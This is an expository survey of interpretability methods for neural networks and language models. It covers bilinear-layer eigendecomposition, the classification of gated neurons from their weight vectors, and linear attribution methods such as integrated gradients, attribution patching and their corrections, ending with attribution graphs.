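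The input (1, −1) is a good discriminating stimulus for unit B, because B responds at 1 and unit A at 0. No stimulus can favour A over B, because B's response is never lower than A's. Suppose that A and B start in separate groups, and the search settles on (1, 1) for A's group and (1, −1) for B's. B responds at 2 to (1, 1) but only at 1 to (1, −1), so the third step would move B into A's group. The procedure works best when each group has a stimulus that only its members respond to. It can merge two groups when one responds to everything that excites the other and to additional stimuli.

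It also returns groups even when the units don't fall into natural kinds. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) tests for natural kinds by adding a term to the training of neuron models that pulls the neurons into clusters. If distinct types exist, this should make the predictions better or the clusters more consistent. The results for excitatory neurons in mouse V1 supported a continuum. Ding and colleagues also found a continuous range, from neurons with a single acceptable image to neurons with highly varied sets of them. A discriminating stimulus might still be useful in such a population, but the border between two groups would be partly arbitrary.

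### Networks whose weights contain the products

All of these methods estimate nonlinear behaviour from responses. In a bilinear layer, a researcher can instead calculate it from the weights. A bilinear unit is a gated neuron without the nonlinear function, so it simply multiplies two weighted sums:

$$r(x) = (w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\left(w v^\top + v w^\top\right)$$

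The interaction matrix $Q$ gives a weight to every pair of inputs. The gradient at a blank input and the linear filter fitted to Gaussian inputs centred on zero are both zero, even though $Q$ describes the unit completely. The unit's second derivatives are $2Q$ at every input, and a quadratic fit would find the same second derivatives given enough samples.

Take a unit with $w = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$:

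$$r = (2a + b)(a + 2b) = 2a^2 + 5ab + 2b^2, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $Q$ by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−0.5, 0.5). These two directions are the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 4.5 and −0.5. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 turns the response into a sum of squares:

$$r = 4.5\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

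The unit therefore responds strongly when the sum of its inputs is large, whether positive or negative, and a large difference between them weakly suppresses it. This isn't obvious from the original weights, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The eigenvectors don't interact, because the formula has no product of the sum and the difference.

Since 4.5 is much larger than 0.5, the first square alone is often a good approximation. At (1, 0) it gives 2.25, compared with a true response of 2. But at (1, −1) it gives 0, while the true response is −1, so a small eigenvalue can matter for inputs that point along its eigenvector.

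*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced this way of breaking bilinear layers into eigenvectors, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) extended it to larger models. A layer's output in any chosen direction is a weighted sum of its bilinear units' responses. The interaction matrix for that output is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices, so one decomposition describes the whole layer's effect on that output.

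Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and decomposed the output for each digit into eigenvectors. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the leading positive eigenvectors matched its top stroke and lower curve, while negative ones matched features of other digits. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Models trained from different starting weights had similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

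They also trained a model on a task with a known rule, which was to recognise images that resemble either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with light and dark swapped. The decomposition produced one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target digit. Because this filter's response is squared, it is the same for the digit and its negative, so the one filter implements the rule. A linear filter would have opposite responses to the two.

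### A product in a language model

Pearce and colleagues then looked for interactions in a small language model with six bilinear layers, trained on children's stories. They described the activity before and after a layer using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features. One output feature responds to words such as "not" and "never", and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its interaction matrix has large entries for pairs of a negation feature and a feature that promotes negative words, but entries close to zero for either feature paired with itself.

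If $n$ is the strength of the negation and $s$ the strength of the negative sentiment, the main term is close to a multiple of the product

$$ns = \tfrac14(n+s)^2 - \tfrac14(n-s)^2$$

Either feature alone at strength 1 gives $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$, while both together give $1 - 0 = 1$. The real matrix has the same structure, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The gradient of the product with respect to the sentiment feature is $n$, so in a sentence with no negation it is zero and would not show what the feature does after "not".

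The two leading eigenvectors reproduced the output feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when counting only the inputs that activated it. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In their broader survey of three language models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, again counting only inputs that activated the feature.

These correlations depend heavily on how long the autoencoder trains. In one comparison, training sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A low correlation could therefore mean that the feature list is unfinished, even if the layer has a simple structure. Because the feature lists come from data, the method no longer relies on weights alone at this stage.

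The matrix describes one bilinear layer exactly, but not a stack of them, because the output of two layers contains products of four inputs and each further layer doubles that number. The matrix's eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular to one another, while the features a network uses may not be, and Pearce and colleagues warn that a single eigenvector could mix several meanings.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a common gated design, at least in small models. After training on the same amount of data from the children's stories, the bilinear model had a loss (prediction error) of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU. After the same training time, SwiGLU's loss was 1.336. A larger obstacle is that widely used language models keep the nonlinear function in their gates. Fitting a polynomial to such a layer gives a matrix that describes only the approximation.

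Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from the gates of a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters over 120 million tokens, then trained the model for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function and had the same extra training. The conversion makes the weights easier to analyse but changes the network, so a product found in the converted model may not have existed in the original.

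## Language-model neurons classified by their weights

Pearce and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from a model's gates so that they could read products from its weights. Models that use SwiGLU, such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, keep this function (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026).

A researcher can classify every gated neuron in a model by comparing each neuron's weight vectors with one another. This takes less than a minute and requires no input text. But weight vectors are linear summaries, so neurons in the same class may behave differently.

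### Neurons that read one direction or two

A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, the unembedding, to score every possible next token. Researchers often treat a direction in the stream as representing a concept, such as "the next word is *review*".

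An ordinary neuron has two weight vectors. In the form that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give for GPT-2, it adds

$$\sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where $x$ is a normalised copy of the stream, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the rectifier. The neuron reads the direction $w_{\text{in}}$ and writes the direction $w_{\text{out}}$. Its activation, the number that multiplies $w_{\text{out}}$, is that of a linear-nonlinear unit.

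A gated neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results:

$$r(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The neuron then adds $r(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Swish looks like a rectifier but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of −0.28. Swish(3) is about 2.86 and Swish(−1) is about −0.27. The gate is open when its reading is positive and closed when it is negative. The last column of the table assumes that the neuron's output vector points in the same direction as its input vector.

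| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Effect on the direction $w_{\text{in}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Strengthens it |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Strengthens it (already negative, it becomes more so) |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Weakens it |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Weakens it |

The gradient changes along with the behaviour. When the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 2, the gradient is about $2.9\,w_{\text{in}} + 2.2\,w_{\text{gate}}$. If the gate reading is −1 instead, the gradient is about $-0.27\,w_{\text{in}} + 0.14\,w_{\text{gate}}$, so the coefficient of $w_{\text{in}}$ has changed sign.

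At $x = 0$ the gradient vanishes for every gated neuron without bias terms, whatever its weights. Near zero, Swish(t) is approximately $t/2$, so the leading term of the activation is half the product of the two readings:

$$r(x) \approx \tfrac12\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Near zero, then, a gated neuron behaves like a bilinear unit.

But real inputs never come near zero, because the model normalises the stream before each layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the stream vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, every input has length 64 before the model applies a learned scale to each dimension. The gate reading can still be small if the input is nearly perpendicular to $w_{\text{gate}}$, and then the approximation is good. But for readings of 3 and 2, the approximation gives 3, about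 half of the true activation.

### Six classes from three vectors

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by comparing what they write with what they read. They use the cosine of the angle between weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a neuron's effect unchanged, so the sign of the cosine between gate and output carries no information. They therefore use only its size. With a threshold of 0.5, this gives six classes:

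| Class | Cosine of input and output | Size of cosine of gate and output | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 192,377 |

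An enrichment neuron might detect *review* in the stream and add more of it, while a depletion neuron would subtract some. The conditional versions do this only when the gate detects something else, such as an expected verb. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate's direction, by an amount that depends on an unrelated input reading. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction that it does not read. (The counts include neurons that Gerstner and Schütze call atypical, because the third cosine, between gate and input, does not fit the pattern.)

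A cosine of 0.5 between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is far beyond chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. But only a quarter of the squared length of $w_{\text{out}}$ then lies along $w_{\text{in}}$, so most of what the neuron writes is in other directions. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that such neurons add related information, such as *Dublin* after detecting *Ireland*. The "orthogonal" label is also imprecise, because these neurons often belong to clusters centred away from zero.

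They applied the method to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between input and output was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Conditional enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers, while depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, wrote a direction similar to one they read. More than 80 per cent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The first layer varied more between models. In Yi-6B, 68 per cent of first-layer neurons were conditional enrichment neurons.

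Gerstner and Schütze propose that the early-middle layers enrich the model's representation of concepts, and that later layers remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. Their proposal is consistent with the cosines and with other research on how these models recall facts, but they did not test it by removing neurons of one class and measuring the effect.

### Double checking

In most neurons the gate and input vectors were nearly perpendicular, but the case studies showed that they often detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and illustrate it with vectors in a plane. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so each can serve as a partial test for a concept represented by (1, 1).

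Using two different vectors makes the neuron more selective. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly wherever the first coordinate is large and positive. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates must be large and positive for a strong response. With Swish, the activation is also positive when both coordinates are negative, though it is smaller (0.27 at (−1, −1), compared with 0.73 at (1, 1)). Gerstner and Schütze say that the activation is positive only when both coordinates are positive, which would be true with a rectifier.

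### Six neurons in context

To compare weights with behaviour, Gerstner and Schütze chose one neuron of each class from OLMo-7B. They looked at which tokens the weight vectors resembled, then ran the model on 20 million tokens of text to find the contexts that activated each neuron most.

| Class | Size of cosine of gate and output | Cosine of input and output | Main output token | A context with very strong activation |
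|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.505 | 0.706 | review | The end of an e-book's description |
| Conditional enrichment | 0.412 | 0.598 | well | "Oh", before ", well" |
| Depletion | 0.722 | −0.854 | again | A full stop before "Meanwhile" |
| Conditional depletion | 0.499 | −0.578 | these | A remark on how social media tools come and go |
| Proportional change | 0.581 | −0.418 | when | "at", where "at once" would fit |
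| Orthogonal output | 0.406 | 0.067 | there | "here or", before "there" |

The weights of the enrichment neurons matched well with the contexts where these neurons were most active. For example, the neuron for *review* was most active where a review was about to begin.

The conditional depletion neuron promotes *these* when the stream contains *today* or *nowadays* but not *these*, which makes sense because "these days" would fit. Its class depends partly on where the threshold is set, since its gate–output cosine is 0.499 and a value of 0.501 would make it a plain depletion neuron.

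Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, returned to the depletion neuron for *again* with a tool that counts how often each combination of signs occurs and shows text examples for each. The neuron writes *again*, and both its gate and its input vector point toward "not *again*". Because the two vectors are similar (cosine 0.72), they expected the gate and input readings usually to have the same sign, making the activation positive. Instead, the gate reading was positive and the input reading negative 67.7 per cent of the time.

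The angle between the two vectors is 44 degrees, so this combination would occur only about 12 per cent of the time if inputs pointed equally often in every direction. Real inputs presumably share some component that raises one reading and lowers the other. This cannot be determined from the weights, because it depends on what the rest of the model adds to the stream.

When the gate was open and the input reading was negative, the neuron suppressed *again*, often where the next word was an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". The clearest pattern appeared in the 17 per cent of cases where both readings were negative. In these cases, *again* was usually a plausible next word, as after "once", and the neuron made it more likely, so this depletion neuron enriched the direction it detected. These activations reached only 1.58, compared with overall extremes of 3.48 and −5.12, so an ordinary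 list of the strongest examples would have left them out.

The six neurons all come from the last layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them largely because their output weights clearly favoured or opposed particular tokens, so they are not a representative sample.

### Classes from contexts and from outputs

Researchers had earlier grouped neurons by the text that activates them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond similarly across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and matched each neuron with its most correlated counterpart in each of the other models. They subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would give. In the medium-sized model, the remaining correlation exceeded their threshold of 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons.

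Most of these neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, a comma in the previous token, the position in the text or medical writing. Neurons matched in this way respond alike by construction, but highly correlated neurons can still differ. Units A and B from earlier, for example, have a correlation of 0.91.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), also define classes by context. They call a neuron positional if the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active exceeds a cut-off of 0.05. This works well for models with rectifiers, in which a neuron is either active or silent. But a gated neuron has four combinations of signs, so "active" doesn't describe its state fully.

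A single context label can also be too coarse. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron in different ranges, with limited overlap. The image neuron that responded most to skiing and more weakly to dogs showed a similar pattern.

A third approach classifies neurons by their output weights alone. Gurnee and colleagues identify prediction neurons, which make a particular set of tokens more likely, and suppression neurons, which make a set less likely. Other neurons change how confident the model's prediction is or switch off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. When Gerstner and Schütze adapted these roles to OLMo-7B, only 2,735 of its 352,256 neurons fit one of them.

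The weight classes and output roles correspond only loosely. The 1,319 prediction neurons fell into all six weight classes, with 826 in the orthogonal output class. Gerstner and Schütze report that most depletion neurons are either prediction neurons or partition neurons, which promote one set of tokens and suppress another. This holds for 124 of the 243 typical depletion neurons (51 per cent), but the share falls to 35 per cent when atypical ones are included.

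Output weights alone do not show whether a gated neuron predicts or suppresses a token, because its activation can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign from the cosine between the neuron's gate and input weights, and admit that this is not very trustworthy. Their rule classifies the *again* neuron as a prediction neuron, although it suppresses *again* about two-thirds of the time.

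### Whether one class means one behaviour

Two neurons in the same weight class can respond to different text. The class depends on the angles between a neuron's vectors, so a neuron for *review* and one for *Egypt* can both be enrichment neurons. They might still share an effect on whatever they detect. A direct test would measure that effect on real text and compare neurons within and between classes. Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested parts of this.

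Using the *GLUScope* data, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input–output cosine and how often its gate is open. The weights therefore predict something about a neuron's behaviour in text. But the class names can mislead, because the neurons that look most like enrichment neurons have open gates least often, and they enrich only when the gate is open.

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured the consequences in ten gated models. They call a neuron strengthening if its output weights point even slightly along its input weights, a much looser condition than a cosine above 0.5. Across models, 53 to 91 per cent of middle-layer neurons were strengthening, but 62 to 83 per cent of gates there were closed at any given token. A strengthening neuron with a closed gate subtracts a little of what its input vector reads, as in the third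 row of the first table.

Each subtraction is small, but thousands of neurons make one at the same time. On average over directions, a gated layer reduced what was in the stream by 15 to 46 per cent, although a fifth to a third of directions grew. So conditional enrichment neurons can dominate a layer that mostly weakens its input. The enrichment hypothesis could still hold for the particular concepts that open a neuron's gate.

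In many models, adjacent layers partly cancel each other. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average cosine between their contributions is −0.184. To test whether the negative part of Swish causes this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training the model while gradually removing that part. The cosine rose to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same extra training with Swish unchanged. Removing the negative part also raised the model's loss by 0.165, so it seems to be useful as well.

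Models without gates have a different pattern in their weights. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained such models and found that 83 per cent of neurons in the medium-sized one wrote against the direction they read. To show that training had produced this pairing, they randomly reassigned the output vectors to different neurons 999 times, and no reassignment matched the original on their measure of how closely reading and writing are related.

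They calculate the direction a neuron reads by averaging its gradient over real inputs. In the ungated models they trained, the pairing usually had the same sign as in the raw weights. In a gated model the sign can be the opposite, because the gate's value multiplies the input weights and is negative on average for a neuron whose gate is usually closed. On most tokens, a gated neuron that looks like an enrichment neuron may therefore act much like an ungated neuron with opposed weights.

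Negative gate readings also matter for specific skills. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that setting only the negative readings of selected neurons to zero sharply reduced scores on grammar tests and had less effect on other tasks. Ablating many more neurons of another kind had a similar effect on overall prediction but largely spared grammar. A classification that assumes a neuron outputs nothing when its gate reading is negative would miss this contribution.

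Weights can tell researchers more about individual neurons when they examine the contents of the weight vectors as well as the angles between them. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's gate vector into several directions, each related to a small set of tokens. They used a language model to describe each direction and to write texts that did and did not match the description. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others in 46 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for random directions.

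This is good evidence that gate weights help predict when a neuron responds. However, the descriptions did not come from weights alone, since they also drew on the texts that activated each direction most. The test also used each neuron's highest activation in a text, which leaves out weak negative activations.

Output weights can identify groups of neurons that matter for a task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their output weights connect to five induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence. Setting the top 1,000 neurons to their average activations removed 19.5 per cent of the model's gain from repetition, compared with a median of 0.1 per cent for random sets of the same size. Doing the same to only the top 100 removed less than 1 per cent, so the ranking identified a large group with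 a shared role but no small set of critical neurons.

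## Linear attributions and the interactions they leave out

Silencing a neuron shows directly what it contributes to the output, but each test requires another run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, processes a 1,024-token prompt, which is too many to test one by one.

Linear attribution is the usual substitute, because it can often estimate every input's contribution in a few runs of the network. But a sum of separate contributions has no term for an effect that depends on two inputs together, so the method has to divide that effect between them or leave it out.

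### Three attributions and what they hold fixed

Let $f$ be the response, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline input. Gradient times input multiplies the change in each input by the slope of the response at $x$:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The name comes from the common case of a zero baseline. The formula uses a single slope for the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, so the contributions add up to the full change in response if $f$ changes linearly along that line. A rectifier network without biases meets this condition for a zero baseline, because doubling its input doubles its output.

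Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses the average slope along that line instead:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The slope can now vary, but the path is fixed because all the inputs move from the baseline together and in proportion. For any differentiable response, the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the response is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, as it is for unit B, each contribution also equals the effect of changing that input alone.

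Attribution patching uses the gradient inside a network to approximate activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt, and recomputes the later layers. Kramár and colleagues, for example, paired a prompt about Barcelona, which the model should complete with "Spain", with one about Beijing. If $a$ is the activation on the first prompt, $a'$ its value on the second and $M$ a score for the model's answer, the true effect and the estimate are

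$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

The estimate uses the slope of the rest of the network at the first prompt and treats it as constant. It is exact if the score changes linearly as this one activation moves from $a$ to $a'$, even if the network is nonlinear in other respects. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

The method also works for connections between components. The version in *MIB* (2025) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the slope of the score with respect to the receiving component's input. Even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 such connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

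### OR and AND

Consider two units whose inputs are between 0 and 1:

$$\text{OR} = \min(1,\, a+b) \qquad \text{AND} = ab$$

Both output 0 when the inputs are 0 and 1 when the inputs are 1. The table gives the attributions at $a = b = 1$ with a baseline of 0.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input, each input | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of gradient times input | 0 | 2 |
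| Response after removing one input | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

As the inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slope of OR with respect to each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The slope of AND rises steadily from 0 to 1. Both slopes average 0.5, so integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both units, although only AND needs both inputs.

Gradient times input distinguishes the units, but its contributions add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, when the actual change is 1 for both. Each contribution correctly gives the effect of removing that input alone, which is nothing for OR and the whole response for AND. Attribution patching would be exact here too, because each unit is linear in one input while the other stays at 1. The single gradient accounts for changes to one input at a time, rather than the joint change from baseline to input that integrated gradients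 covers.

Dividing the total differently would not help, because any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give 0.5 to every input of both units. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to that claim, and gives sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. But these results concern how to divide the total, which is the same for OR and AND.

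The attributions leave out the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. It is negative for OR, where either input alone is enough, and positive for AND, where the inputs have an effect only when both are present. In this example, integrated gradients assigns each input its effect alone plus half of the interaction, which is $1 - 0.5$ for OR and $0 + 0.5$ for AND.

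### Saturation and cancellation

At (1, 1), OR is saturated, meaning that small changes to its inputs have no effect. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in the attention heads of language models. A head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the gradient with respect to its score is nearly zero, even if the second prompt would change the weight a lot.

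If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. Suppose the key's score falls from 6 to −2. Its attention weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is $-8 \times 0.0025$, or −0.02, which misses almost all of the effect.

A different problem can arise from cancellation, when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total falls to 0.001, which is a hundred times too small and makes the component look irrelevant.

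Kramár and colleagues tested for both problems in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect and by true effect, and found that attribution patching had placed many of them far too low, especially keys and queries. They correct saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. The correction takes less compute than two forward passes for all keys and queries, and it accounted for most of the improvement in the attention example they plot.

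To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would leave an estimate of 1, so the component would no longer look irrelevant.

The evidence that cancellation caused the worst misses is mixed. For three neurons that this correction rescued, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios are far above the median of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect, as expected if an opposing indirect effect cancelled most of the direct one. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so its miss must have another explanation, perhaps two indirect paths with opposite signs.

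Kramár and colleagues measured success by how many forward passes it takes to find the components with the largest effects. They did not assess how accurate the estimated sizes were or how often attribution patching overrated a component. Their results therefore support using attribution patching to rank components, and later work has examined how large its errors are.

### Correcting the estimate

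*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) divides the linear estimate's error into a part that comes from the second derivatives and a remainder. The first part is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $a$. Computing it takes one additional backward pass. Dividing its size by the size of the linear estimate gives a reliability score, and a reliability score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

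For the saturated attention weight above, this score is 4, which correctly indicates a problem. The correction doesn't help much, though, because the second derivative at 6 is also close to zero. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and applies the correction at each one.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate | −0.02 |
| With one second-order correction | −0.10 |
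| With five smaller corrected steps | −0.92 |
| True change | −0.88 |

Zhang and Wang report that five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients avoids the same problem by averaging slopes along the path, but Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale.

Correcting the estimates with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function made them worse. The curvature of the whole network downstream was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). A description of one neuron's activation function is therefore little help in predicting how reliable a linear attribution to that neuron will be.

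Another approach changes the backward pass. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat several nonlinear parts of a transformer as constants when they compute the slope, including the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scale factors. They tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers (which contain its neurons), estimates from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true patching effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP.

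This is a large improvement, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true effect. The comparison also covers only one task with 100 prompts. The improvement was greatest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Jafari and colleagues halve the gradient at the multiplication in a gate. For AND, their rule gives each input 0.5, the same as integrated gradients. Whether halving is right depends on what the researcher removes. If one earlier component supplies both factors, so that $a = b$, removing it changes the response by 1, which the halved gradient predicts correctly, while the ordinary gradient predicts 2. If the component supplies only one factor, the ordinary gradient is right and the halved one is too small. GPT-2's neurons have no gates, so this rule cannot explain the improvement there.

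Edin and colleagues use a similar rule in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). Where factors are multiplied together, they divide the gradient by the number of factors. They also flatten the attention weights before taking the gradient, to counter what they call self-repair, in which the attention mechanism compensates for a change. Self-repair resembles OR, where one input makes up for the loss of the other.

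Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of attribution patching's error in a GPT-2 example, and that errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly and add the median error to the estimates they have not checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

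On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts about facts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent. On another task, the same approach raised the error of one model's averages by 52 per cent, so each correction should be tested before anyone relies on it.

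### Attribution graphs

A researcher may want to trace how the parts of a model affect one another as it produces an answer, as well as measure how much each part matters in total. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace these effects by building a substitute model in which the direct effects between units are exactly linear. They applied this method to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

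They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of learned features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, outputs zero unless its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and can write to every later MLP output. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

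To remove this mismatch for a chosen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the scale factors in the normalisation layers at their values on that prompt. The substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly, and the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the total weight of all the linear paths from it to feature $t$, the weighted sum that feature $t$ receives is

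$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error constants. Each term is an edge in the attribution graph, calculated as gradient times input with a zero baseline. This calculation is exact because everything between the features is now linear. Pruning then leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20 per cent.

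The thresholds still produce the interactions. Suppose two features each receive edges of 1 from the same two inputs, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 1.5. When both inputs are present, both features receive a total of 2 and are active, and their edges look identical. If one input is removed, the total drops to 1, so the first feature stays on, like OR, and the second switches off, like AND. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check the thresholds as well as the edges.

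Ameisen and colleagues use the same property to explain how their models add numbers. A feature's weighted sum gets one contribution from the first number and another from the second, so

$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4)$$

If the feature is active for both sums on the left, it must be active for at least one on the right. A feature that reads the two numbers directly therefore cannot respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and only to those pairs. The models need an intermediate step, and the graphs represent the interaction as separate features for specific combinations, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9.

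Freezing the attention weights also causes the method's most serious limitation, which is that its graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right answer but not how it identified that answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs in such cases can be essentially useless.

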